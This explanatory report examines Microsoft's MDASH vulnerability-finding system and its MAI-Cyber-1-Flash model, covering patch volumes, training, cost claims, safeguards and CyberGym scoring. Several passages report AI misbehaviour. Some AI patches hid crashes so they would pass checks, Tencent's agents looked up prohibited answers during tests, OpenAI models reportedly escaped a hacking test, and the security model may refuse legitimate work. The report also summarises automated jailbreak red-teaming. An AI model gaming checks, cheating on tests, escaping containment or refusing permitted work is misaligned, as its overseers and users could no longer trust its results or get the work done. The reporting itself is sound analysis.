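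Microsoft also connected MDASH to developers' everyday tools. A validated finding can appear on GitHub as an alert next to the proposed code change under review. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building and releasing software, it can block a release and create a task to fix the problem. In Defender, the company's main line of security products, it appears alongside information about current attacks and how the software is running, which helps teams decide what to fix first. Microsoft (2026) had announced a direct link between Defender and GitHub's code security tools at its Build conference on 2 June. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reported that the company was expanding the preview of MDASH at the same time. Microsoft opened the preview to selected US government customers in September, according to MeriTalk.

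Windows needed a larger installation. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), which Windows chief Pavan Davuluri wrote in July, describes dedicated cloud infrastructure with two pipelines. One scans critical parts of Windows and puts the findings through debate. The other, designed for Windows, tries to prove the findings that survive, so that engineers receive only the most certain ones. This suggests that debate alone let through more false alarms than the engineers could comfortably handle.

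### The burden of patching

Davuluri warned customers to expect more fixes in each release. Microsoft's monthly totals of fixes had been rising slowly until then, and afterwards they rose very fast. *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the totals up to September. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the October total, and Krebs on Security gives the November total. Other outlets give somewhat different totals because they count different things.

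| Month in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed on Patch Tuesday |
|---|---|
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,093 |

A year earlier, Microsoft had been fixing about 100 a month. By November 2026 it had fixed more than 5,100 since January.

Other organisations are also disclosing more vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large software and hardware organisations, including Microsoft, disclosed each month. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The count reached roughly 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautioned that better tools may not explain the whole rise, because people may also be looking harder. More disclosures will probably follow, since these figures include only the flaws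 that organisations have made public. Anthropic says its Project Glasswing alone has identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of comparable severity.

The objection to finding so many bugs is that someone has to deal with them. For *Microsoft's Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security*, Alspach (2026) interviewed executives at companies that run computer systems for other businesses. They saw the July release as a sign that managing vulnerabilities was about to become far harder. Even describing the releases has become difficult. In Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), Dustin Childs, who reviews them every month for a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, said he was out of ideas for presenting so many bugs and asked readers for new ones.

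Microsoft replies that MDASH produces findings engineers can act on. These findings have been through debate and often come with an input that reproduces the flaw, whereas a scanner that produces only suspicions creates a backlog. Microsoft also says that each finding goes through the same process as any other code change, with an owner and a fix at the end. Kim likewise describes MDASH as a system that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes.

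The part about proof is convincing, at least for software developers, who would otherwise have to investigate every suspected flaw themselves. The part about fixes was less settled at the time. None of the five stages that Microsoft described in May writes a patch, and in June the company still listed fixing flaws at scale among its next goals. In July Davuluri wrote that AI was proposing fixes to Windows engineers, pointing out related problems elsewhere in the code and choosing which tests to run, while people still reviewed the code. This review is necessary because many patches in the DARPA contest passed every automatic check and were still wrong, but the number of qualified reviewers limits how fast fixes can safely appear.

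OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, shows how much work systems like MDASH can create for reviewers. It describes a pipeline with much the same stages. In one run, the pipeline validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Finding flaws and drafting patches are now cheap enough that maintainers' attention may be the scarcer resource, although OpenAI reported that the maintainers were moving quickly.

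A proof of concept makes no difference to customers, who have to test an update, install it and often restart their machines however well Microsoft's engineers understood the flaw. This is less work than the raw totals suggest, because Microsoft bundles its monthly Windows fixes. The 723 Windows flaws in September's release did not require 723 installations. But a bundle with more changes is more likely to break something, and customers cannot install the few urgent fixes and postpone the rest. Delay has also become riskier. Microsoft acknowledged in May that AI helps people study patches faster, and those people include attackers. It also told customers to be ready for more emergency updates between the monthly releases.

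Microsoft advises customers to rank vulnerabilities by how exposed a system is and how much damage an attack could do, and to pay less attention to the total number. It also offers tools that install updates automatically, some without a restart, and optional previews that let customers test some changes two weeks early. If an update causes problems, Known Issue Rollback can undo the change responsible and leave the security protections in place. This is useful when the fault lies in a change unrelated to security, but it is harder to see how it would help if the security fix itself were at fault, since undoing the fix would expose the machine again.

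So far, the larger releases have not come with more attacks. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers were already using two of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in July. *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026) reported the same number in September and no flood of exploits. Researchers cited in the article advised customers to concentrate on their own exposure. October and November had one such flaw each. These counts support Microsoft's view that defenders are mostly finding flaws before attackers do. However, they cover only attacks known by the day of each release, and the customers most at risk are those who have still not installed the update weeks later.

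## MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft's first security model

Before the July launch, the best version of MDASH Microsoft offered ran entirely on OpenAI's models: GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. Microsoft trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to take over most of their work at a lower cost.

### Size and design

According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the model has 137 billion parameters, the numerical values it learns in training, but only 5 billion are active at a time. This is because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture of experts contains many small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few for each token. The name is a little misleading, since the division of labour emerges during training and an expert rarely matches a human speciality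 such as cryptography.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash therefore does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. It needs far more memory, though, because the router may pick any expert next, so all 137 billion parameters have to be loaded. Microsoft can still run it on H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, according to Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier*, published the week of the launch. That probably helps with cost, since newer chips are expensive and in demand.

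The model reads and writes only text and can take in about 256,000 tokens at once, or around 25,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line. That is a tiny part of a codebase like Windows, so the model still needs MDASH's index to bring distant pieces of code together.

### How Microsoft trained it

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash descends from Microsoft's flagship reasoning model, which has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*. Microsoft built a programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, from a checkpoint of the flagship, a copy saved partway through training.

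According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), the developers next lightly trained the programming model to imitate examples, so that it would follow instructions and formats reliably. They then trained it on about two million artificial tasks, from simple to complex, and finally had it practise in more than 150,000 environments. They released it on 2 June in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, less than eight weeks before the security version.

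Microsoft does not explain how it got a 137-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter one. It may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists a dataset labelled "RKLD", which probably stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure developers often use for this kind of training.

For the security version, Microsoft added tasks in preparing a code repository, scanning it for vulnerabilities, writing proofs of concept and making patches. All but patching correspond to stages of MDASH, and Microsoft says it designed the model and the harness together.

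Microsoft also trained the model in executable security environments, which contain real software that the model can build and run. Microsoft has not published the exact set-up, but in this kind of training a model usually receives a program and a goal, such as writing an input that triggers a flaw. It makes many attempts, the environment runs each one, and an automatic check of the outcome determines a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, suits the search for vulnerabilities because software can detect a crash automatically and nobody has to write an example solution.

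However, the result can only be as good as the check. If a patch only has to stop the program from crashing, one that hides the crash earns the same reward as one that fixes the cause. Some of the AI-written patches for flaws from the DARPA contest hid the crash in this way.

### What went into the training data

The model's training data totaled more than 10 trillion tokens. Most of it came from Wikipedia, web pages, books, licensed text, and public code on GitHub.

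Suleyman and Gallot attributed the system's cost saving partly to "access to uniquely rich historical training data". The data summary offers little support for this. The only data it lists from users of Microsoft's other products is GitHub Copilot prompts from people on the free and individual paid plans who had not opted out. It does not mention security signals or records of real attacks, and Microsoft answered on the form that there were no further sources.

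Some of that history may have reached the model indirectly. Microsoft built MDASH's specialised agents from past CVEs and patches, and could have built practice tasks the same way. But the security signals Microsoft collects seem more likely to help future models than to explain how this one performs.

Suleyman and Gallot also described security work as a live loop in which defenders' results keep improving the models. However, Microsoft is not collecting new data to update this model, so improvements have to wait for a later version.

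The description of the MAI-Thinking-1 family as built "from scratch, in-house" needs a small qualification. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, among other models, to label and sort training data and to write descriptions of public code, but it generated the artificial programming tasks with its own models.

### How MDASH divides the work

Microsoft's figures for the new model's share of MDASH range from 80% to 95%. According to the model card, Microsoft replaced 80% of the system's existing models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Suleyman and Gallot wrote that the model can handle up to 90% of all tasks, leaving GPT-5.4 the exceptionally hard ones. Weston told Axios that it performs roughly 95% of the work.

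These figures could all be true. The 80% seems to count positions in the harness, so if ten roles each had an OpenAI model, eight would now have Microsoft's. Those eight roles could easily account for more than 80% of the tasks, because routine jobs such as a first reading of the code come up most often. The 90% is the most that Microsoft designed the model to handle, so the average may be lower. Weston might mean tasks, tokens or computing time by "work". An outsider would need the model's share of tokens to calculate the cost, and Microsoft has not clearly given it.

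Microsoft also has not described how MDASH identifies hard tasks. It might assign models by role, with GPT-5.4 always doing the most demanding reasoning. The replacement of whole models suggests something like this. Or the small model might try every task first and pass on those it cannot solve, which is closer to the account in The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*.

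If the small model always goes first, MDASH has to run both models on every hard task, which adds cost. The arrangement also works only when the small model fails noticeably. If it overlooks a flaw while auditing code, it produces no finding to pass on, so GPT-5.4 might never examine that code.

Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for the toughest tasks, as The Decoder's headline emphasised, but the dependence is looser than it sounds because MDASH's operators can change the panel of models. Microsoft also did not need OpenAI's latest model. Axios listed the newer GPT-5.5-Cyber among the competitors that scored lower on CyberGym.

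### The claim of half the cost

In their announcement, Suleyman and Gallot promise "world-class performance at 50% of the cost of leading models". The 50% saving they give further down is only relative to Microsoft's own best earlier version of MDASH, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex.

Microsoft's other pages make the difference less clear. *Optimizing the frontier* puts the 50% figure directly after Microsoft's claim to have beaten Anthropic's Mythos, so most readers would conclude that the system costs half as much as Mythos. The product page, Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, again makes the comparison with "leading models", but describes the performance only as "comparable". None of these pages gives a cost for Mythos or any other competitor. Only the comparison with the older MDASH has a stated basis.

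A made-up example helps to show what a saving of half would involve. Suppose MAI-Cyber-1-Flash costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-5.4 and handles 90% of the tokens. Compared with a system that uses GPT-5.4 for everything, the cost is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

or 19%. The table gives the same calculation for other assumptions. All the prices are hypothetical, and the percentages show the total cost relative to an all-GPT-5.4 system.

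| Small model's cost per token, relative to GPT-5.4 | It handles 80% of tokens | 90% of tokens | 95% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| One tenth | 28% | 19% | 14.5% |
| One twentieth | 24% | 14.5% | about 10% |

In every case the saving is larger than the one Microsoft reported. One likely reason is that hard tasks use more tokens. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token, and GPT-5.4 uses about 44% of the tokens, the total cost is half that of using GPT-5.4 for everything. To use that share while handling only 10% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 would need about seven times as many tokens per task as the small model. This is quite possible for tasks such as writing an input with a complicated structure.

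The other likely reason is that the old system was already fairly cheap. It included GPT-5.4 mini, and smaller models did much of the debating. If it cost 38% as much as an all-GPT-5.4 system, a fall to 19% would be the halving that Microsoft describes.

So the claim is believable, and even modest for a model with so few active parameters. But outsiders cannot check it, because Microsoft did not disclose several things at the launch:

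- what MAI-Cyber-1-Flash costs per token
- how the tokens divide between it and GPT-5.4
- whether the saving is per scan, per task or per confirmed vulnerability
- what code the two versions of MDASH scanned for the comparison
- whether the cost includes compiling and running programs to prove a flaw, which a cheaper model does not make any cheaper
- whether customers pay half as much, or only Microsoft does

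The closest public price is for the parent model, which LLM Reference's *MAI-Code-1-Flash on Microsoft Foundry* listed in June at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Microsoft might price MAI-Cyber-1-Flash quite differently, since customers can use it only inside another product.

### What the model can do alone

Microsoft also tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash outside MDASH, with a lightweight harness that gave it little more than a command line. The model card gives these results:

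| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications | 0.314 |
| CRSBench | The full sequence of work in an automated system for finding and fixing flaws | 0.651 |
| CyberSecEval4, threat intelligence | Interpreting information about attackers and their methods | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4, malware analysis | Working out what malicious software does | 0.33 |
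| ExploitGym, kernel | Writing exploits for the core of an operating system | 0 |
| ExploitGym, userspace | Writing exploits for ordinary programs | 0 |
| ExploitGym, browser | Writing exploits for web browsers | 0 |

The model did best on CRSBench, the test closest to what it does in MDASH. "CRS" stands for cyber reasoning system, DARPA's term for entries such as Team Atlanta's. Its CyberSecEval4 results are weaker but matter less for now, because MDASH searches source code and does not analyse malware. They could matter more later, since Microsoft also plans to use the model in Perception.

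The model's scores of zero on ExploitGym are the most striking result. The model may still be useful for finding vulnerabilities, because MDASH needs only a proof of concept and not a working exploit.

It is less clear whether the model could not write the exploits or refused to. Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, whose safety training discourages offensive work. A general refusal to write exploits seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model succeeded on nearly a third of CVEBench, which also requires them. Exploits for kernels and browsers are usually much harder to write than those for web applications, so lack of ability probably played a large part. Microsoft could have settled the question by reporting how often the model refused, or by testing a version without the safety training.

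The standalone scores also don't show how much of MDASH's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness. Microsoft credits the new model with raising the system's CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%, but it published no CyberGym score for the model alone. It also gave no scores for other models on the benchmarks in the table, so 0.651 on CRSBench could be excellent or ordinary for a model of this size. Testing the model with only a command line probably understates its ability, since Microsoft trained it to work with MDASH. The most useful comparison would run another small model, such as GPT-5.4 mini, in the same harness and roles.

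### Safeguards

A model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for criminals, so Microsoft's first protection is to restrict access. At launch, the model was available only to selected MDASH customers after a review, and only for defensive work inside MDASH. Weston told Axios that Microsoft would use its existing process for vetting customers and allocating chips.

Axios also reported that a public preview of the model would begin the following week, but the model card describes a private preview. The card is the better source on access terms, and Axios may have confused the model with Perception, whose public preview was due to open then.

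MDASH adds its own controls by keeping customers' data separate, recording activity for later audits and running code in isolated environments with no internet access. These measures make it hard to use the system to attack someone directly, but they do less to stop a customer from scanning another organisation's open-source code and keeping the results. A simple ban on scanning such code would not work because there is often a good reason to do it, as FORGE did with Linux. Much therefore depends on how well Microsoft vets its customers.

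Microsoft also trained the model to forget some harmful material unrelated to cyber defence, such as content that would help people develop weapons, harm themselves or endanger children. Some developers loosen the restrictions on their security models so that the models will help legitimate testers, and Microsoft argued that this can make other kinds of misuse easier. Removing knowledge of weapons is a sensible response, because a code scanner doesn't need it. Removing knowledge cannot eliminate most of the cyber risk, because the knowledge needed to recognise a flaw is also useful for attacking it. Microsoft did not report how thoroughly the model had forgotten the material.

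Microsoft trained the model to carry out defensive security tasks such as patching and to refuse offensive ones such as deploying malware. The model tends to be cautious with ambiguous requests, and Microsoft acknowledged that the model may therefore refuse legitimate work. The company plans to adjust the balance as it learns how customers use the model.

An unnecessary refusal can do more harm in MDASH than in a chat, where the user can see it and rephrase the request. The last stage of MDASH requires an agent to write an input that crashes a program, and the agent might refuse. Unless the harness detects the refusal and gives the task to another model, a real flaw could go unproved. Microsoft published no refusal rate, so customers cannot tell how often such refusals happen.

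### Safety testing

Microsoft's AI red team began its assessment of the finished model with benchmarks of dangerous abilities, including writing malware, finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long, multi-step tasks. The team ran these on an isolated network without access to the internet or Microsoft's working systems. This was a reasonable precaution, given that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities that same month.

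The team also used PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for red teaming AI, to build an automated attacker that tried to jailbreak the model, or get it to do things its safeguards should prevent. The attacker could adapt its approach over several turns of a conversation, and it drew on more than a million such conversations.

A million conversations cover far more than people could test by hand, but Microsoft did not report how many attempts succeeded. If one in a thousand had worked, that would be 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and a determined attacker needs only one that can be repeated.

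Microsoft's security experts then manually tested how well the model could use tools, plan ahead and act without supervision. They also placed it in realistic workflows alongside people. They wanted to know whether outputs that seemed harmless separately could combine into something more dangerous. This matters because the model works through agents, each of which sees only part of a task. Microsoft again described the tests but published no detailed findings.

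Microsoft also invited an independent third party to assess the model before its release. According to the model card, the assessor "identified no critical-severity findings".

The card offers only limited reassurance, though. Microsoft did not name the assessor or describe its methods, how long it had, or whether it tested the model alone or inside MDASH. The statement also does not rule out problems one step below critical. The assessor was looking for risks and ways the model might fail, so its work does not confirm Microsoft's claims about performance or cost, which still rest on Microsoft's own measurements.

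### Later versions

Microsoft followed the first model with version 1.1, and announced MAI Cyber 2 Flash at its Ignite conference on 17 November. The new model can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as its predecessor, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026). It is due to replace the existing Microsoft model in MDASH automatically for eligible customers from mid-December. Microsoft plans to offer it only in its own security products, so developers still cannot buy direct access.

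Microsoft reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash completed 92.3% of the tasks on CyberGym-E2E, a test of finding real vulnerabilities. A larger rival model scored 91.5% with half the reasoning budget. The difference is six or seven of the 813 tasks, so the two are practically level. Microsoft excluded another 92 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On WebExploitBench, the new model scored 40.4%, against 38.4% for another security model with the same reasoning budget.

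Microsoft makes a bolder cost claim than it did in July and gives more detail. It says MAI Cyber 2 Flash costs less than 2% as much per task on CyberGym-E2E as the larger rival. It lists the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and gives $10 and $50 for a larger rival. If this is the same rival as in the test, the new model's tokens cost one-hundredth as much, and the claim holds if the model used fewer than twice as many. These are the costs of running the tests, and Microsoft's customers may pay something different.

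## What the 96% CyberGym score measured

Microsoft's July announcement that it had beaten Mythos, Gemini and GPT relied on a single benchmark, CyberGym. Suleyman and Gallot called it "the gold standard", and their chart put MDASH at 95.95%, about ten points ahead of the best rival. Two and a half weeks later they explained that this number counts crashes of any kind, which is a looser test than the one used for the rivals' scores.

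### What the benchmark asks for

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in open-source software and developers had since patched. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, including curl, the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. A typical project has about 390,000 lines of code in 1,100 files, and a typical patch changes seven lines.

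CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At Level 0, a system gets only the unpatched code and may look for any flaw. Level 1 adds a description of one known flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the patch itself. When Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of tasks without a description (Level 0) and about 9% with one (Level 1).

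Companies mostly publish Level 1 scores, and Microsoft's May score was also for Level 1. At this level, the system gets a description of a vulnerability and has to produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers it. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words, and a language model wrote them from the notes developers left with their patches. The system also gets a compiled copy of the unpatched program, so it can test inputs and revise them.

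To grade an input, the benchmark runs it on the program from before and after the patch, both times with a memory checker. The input succeeds if it crashes only the old version. If both versions crash, the input has probably triggered some other flaw, or the patch was incomplete.

In one task, a program that reads MNG files, which hold animated images, did not check that a certain block in the file was long enough, so it could read past the end of a short one. The task description named the faulty function and the missing condition. An agent using GPT-4.1 searched the code for that function, found a sample image among the project's files and worked from it until the program crashed.

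Level 1 tests whether a system can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found. This is useful because public reports often lack a proof of concept, and a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a flaw from such a report. But Microsoft built MDASH mainly to find flaws that nobody has described. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, almost all in C or C++ programs.

### How the scores rose

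At the benchmark's launch in June 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the full set, and GPT-5 later solved 22.0% of a 300-task sample. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 67% with repeated attempts at each task, according to Dawn Song, the benchmark's senior author, in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025). Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026.

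Microsoft published its first MDASH score in May and a higher one at its Build conference on 2 June, as Georgia Tech's Taesoo Kim notes in *Tech Times*. The July score was the first to involve MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

| Date | System | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Target |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Target |
| May 2026 | MDASH | 88.45% | Target, almost certainly |
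| June 2026 | MDASH, same models, rebuilt pipeline | 96.55% | Any-crash |
| July 2026 | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | Any-crash |

For the June test, Microsoft kept the models it had used in May so that any improvement would come from the rebuilt pipeline. MDASH therefore reached 96.55% before Microsoft added its own model. With that model, it solved nine fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The July change lowered the cost while keeping performance about the same. That matters to anyone paying for frequent scans, but it does not make the system better at proving flaws.

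Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) credits the new model with the rise from 88.4% to 95.95%, but MDASH had already scored above 95.95% in June without that model.

The comparison also mixes two measures. In May, Microsoft presented 88.45% as the top score on CyberGym's public leaderboard. The leaderboard then ranked systems by the share of target vulnerabilities they reproduced. The May score therefore almost certainly counts only those vulnerabilities, while the June and July scores also count crashes caused by other flaws.

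Microsoft has not published a target score for June. The July system's target score is 90.4%, two points above the May score, or about 29 more tasks. This smaller rise combines the effects of the rebuilt pipeline and the new model. The published numbers do not show how much each contributed, or whether the new model helped at all.

### Three ways to count a success

Suleyman and Gallot released the target score on 13 August, in a clarification at the end of their announcement. They gave three scores for the system.

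The image task shows how the measures differ. Suppose MDASH submits two files. File A crashes the program through an unrelated colour-handling error. File B contains the block that is too short, so it triggers the described flaw.

| Measure | What counts as success in the image task | Score | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-crash | Submitting either file | 95.95% | about 1,446 | 61 |
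| Target | Submitting file B, with or without file A | 90.4% | about 1,362 | 145 |
| Final-submission | Choosing file B as the one answer | 86.3% | about 1,300 | 207 |

Under the strictest measure, MDASH failed more than three times as many tasks as it did under the headline measure. In about 84 tasks, it crashed the program only through a different flaw from the one described. In another 62 or so, it earned credit for the target flaw but not for its final answer, most likely because it had found the right input but chosen another. Microsoft said it had filtered out edge cases that CyberGym's evaluator might wrongly accept as valid crashes, so some of the 62 may be such cases.

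Choosing is hard because the system cannot run its inputs on the patched program. It has to judge from the code and the crash whether it has triggered the right flaw. Atuin, a multi-agent system from the Chinese technology company Tencent (2026), first scored 85.1%. After talking to the CyberGym team, Tencent found that part of the run had improperly used feedback from the benchmark's server, including results from the patched program. Tencent replaced the feedback with an agent that checks whether a crash fits the description, and the score fell only to 84.0%. A system can apparently make this judgement fairly well without the server's feedback.

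CyberGym introduced the final-submission rule in July. The rule suits an engineer who receives a bug report with one input attached and wants that input to demonstrate the reported flaw. An engineer who receives many crashes instead still has to do part of the work by sorting through them.

One could reasonably count any crash, because customers buy MDASH to find whatever flaws their code contains, and an unexpected crash may reveal an unknown one. In Wang and colleagues' first tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched programs. These led the researchers to nine zero-days and 18 incomplete patches.

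Only 35 of the 759 inputs still crashed the latest version of the software, and several of those triggered the same flaw. Most of the rest had triggered old problems that were no longer present. CyberGym's tasks use old versions of programs in which fuzzing has often found several flaws, so a system that misses its target may still cause a crash through a different flaw. The any-crash score therefore overstates how often MDASH triggered the flaw it was assigned.

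### The lead over rivals

The four rivals on the July chart scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. The highest was apparently GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that it led on all the main security benchmarks. Microsoft did not say which measure the rivals' scores used, but they were almost certainly target scores, since the leaderboard ranked systems that way and the CyberGym paper defines success that way. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks.

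On the chart, MDASH leads the best rival by 10.35 points and the weakest by 12.75. With its target score, the leads shrink by about half, to 4.8 and 7.2 points. With its final-submission score, they are 0.7 and 3.1 points, but that comparison is probably unfair to MDASH, since the rivals may have submitted several inputs per task and received credit if any worked. Microsoft can therefore still say that MDASH beat the models on its chart, though by much less than the chart shows.

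The chart also left out the strongest competitor. On the day of Microsoft's launch, Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, announced in *Atlas* that its own multi-agent system was first on the leaderboard with 90.9%. CircleID's *Microsoft Launches AI Cybersecurity Model to Boost MDASH Performance and Cut Costs* noted that Microsoft's new score was not yet on the leaderboard. With 90.4%, MDASH would have come second, about eight tasks behind. If Wiz's score followed the new final-submission rule, the gap was 4.6 points.

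A difference of eight tasks means little in practice. Still, Microsoft argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. By that argument, Wiz's system was a more natural comparison than four models from other companies.

### Where MDASH failed in June

MDASH scored 96.55% in June. Microsoft then studied the 52 tasks in which MDASH had caused no crash that counted, and traced eight failures to the scan stage, ten to the validate stage and 34 to the prove stage.

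In the scan stage, MDASH sometimes looked in the wrong place. In one task, the only description of the flaw was that the program failed to check the size of its output when it found a "tag". This identifies the type of flaw but gives hardly any clue to its location in a large project. In another task, MDASH prioritized ordinary C code and neglected the part that splits the input into pieces, where the flaw was. Microsoft had noticed a similar problem in May. Of the findings that targeted the wrong area, 82% came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

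MDASH's validate stage rejected ten correct findings. One concerned memory that a program used after releasing it. The auditor had described this as a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory, but had not identified code that did so. Because the description was vague, the debaters could not find such code either and dismissed the finding.

Most failures came in the prove stage, where complex file formats and difficult builds hindered MDASH. When it resorted to fuzzing, it sometimes ran out of time. In other cases, MDASH crashed its own copy of the program, but the same input did not crash the benchmark's copy, for example because the two had different build settings. A developer might be happy with such a result, so these failures partly reflect the test conditions.

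This analysis probably leaves out the larger group of misses. Tasks in which MDASH triggered the wrong flaw counted as successes in June, and Microsoft did not examine them. In July there were about 84 such tasks, compared with 61 in which MDASH caused no valid crash. Anyone who plans to rely on its proofs would benefit from knowing why it triggered the wrong flaw.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 failed tasks. It added GPT-5.5 to the models that search for and check flaws, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the inputs. This version solved 19 tasks. When other models wrote the inputs instead, working from the same findings, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 23. Microsoft projected any-crash scores of 97.8%, 97.9% and 98.1% for the three versions, assuming each would still solve every task the old one had solved.

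This assumption is generous, because a language model can fail a task on one run and solve it on another. If a system had an even chance of solving each of 104 hard tasks, it would fail about 52 on the first run. If it then retried those 52, it would solve about 26 of them without having improved at all. Microsoft reported no second run with the old models, so some of the gain may come from the extra try.

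The details give better evidence that newer models helped. GPT-5.5 named the exact line that leads to the memory being released in the flaw that the debaters had dismissed, which gave them something definite to check. In an audio task that only GPT-5.5-Cyber solved, the model tracked a value inside the program and turned the problem into a numerical search. Microsoft cautioned that 52 tasks are too few to show which model is generally best at writing proofs.

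### Known answers and company-run tests

Companies run CyberGym themselves and report their own scores. When MDASH took first place in May, GeekWire pointed out that no independent party had verified any score on the leaderboard, including Anthropic's. The CyberGym team provides some oversight, as Tencent's correction shows. But testers can use the public code to repeat a test only if they also have the system, and MDASH is available only to selected customers.

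The answers are also partly public. The software flaws in CyberGym became known between January 2017 and April 2025, and anyone can read the patches. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two ways this can distort a test. A model may have learned about the solution in training, or an agent may find it during the test, for instance on the internet or in files left in the test environment.

Wang and colleagues looked for the first problem by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier tasks and 12.5% of the later ones, and the other three models showed no statistically significant difference either. This is reassuring about those models, but the later groups had only 88 to 142 tasks, and the models solved few of them. The comparison is also hard to repeat with current models, since their training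 data may well extend past the newest flaw in the set. Vals AI, a company that tests models, avoids the problem by using flaws collected after CyberGym's original period.

Tencent's test shows how common the second problem can be. Tencent left internet access open and told its agents not to search for known vulnerabilities, then reviewed the successful runs and discarded 127 in which agents had looked up prohibited information. Microsoft's posts from June and July do not describe a similar review. Microsoft did take the sensible precaution of keeping OSS-Fuzz's builds and sample inputs out of the CyberGym test because they might contain known answers, even though it planned to use them in real work.

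Comparing a system with a single model is also difficult because the software around a model, its harness, affects the score. Zhipu AI reported that its model GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, while Tencent's system scored 84.0% with the same model. That 15.3-point difference is about three times MDASH's lead over the best model on Microsoft's chart, so the harness could account for the whole lead.

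Making the attempts more varied also helps. In the original tests, four agents using GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. A system with more than 100 specialised agents can benefit from this variety in a way that a single agent cannot.

### Crowding at the top

Other systems soon passed the score that had put Wiz in first place. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, reached 93.2% on 8 August, and TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, announced 97% on 26 August in Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). In TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, the company gave these positions for late August:

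| Rank | System | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| 2 | Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| 5 | Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| 6 | DoGNAVY | DARKNAVY | 90.8% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| 12 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

The 91.0% for MDASH does not match any of Microsoft's three scores. On 13 August, Microsoft had said its leaderboard score was 86.3%. Microsoft may have submitted a newer result, or the difference may come from TrendAI's sources, which included another website as well as CyberGym. Either way, the systems in third to sixth place are only about six tasks apart.

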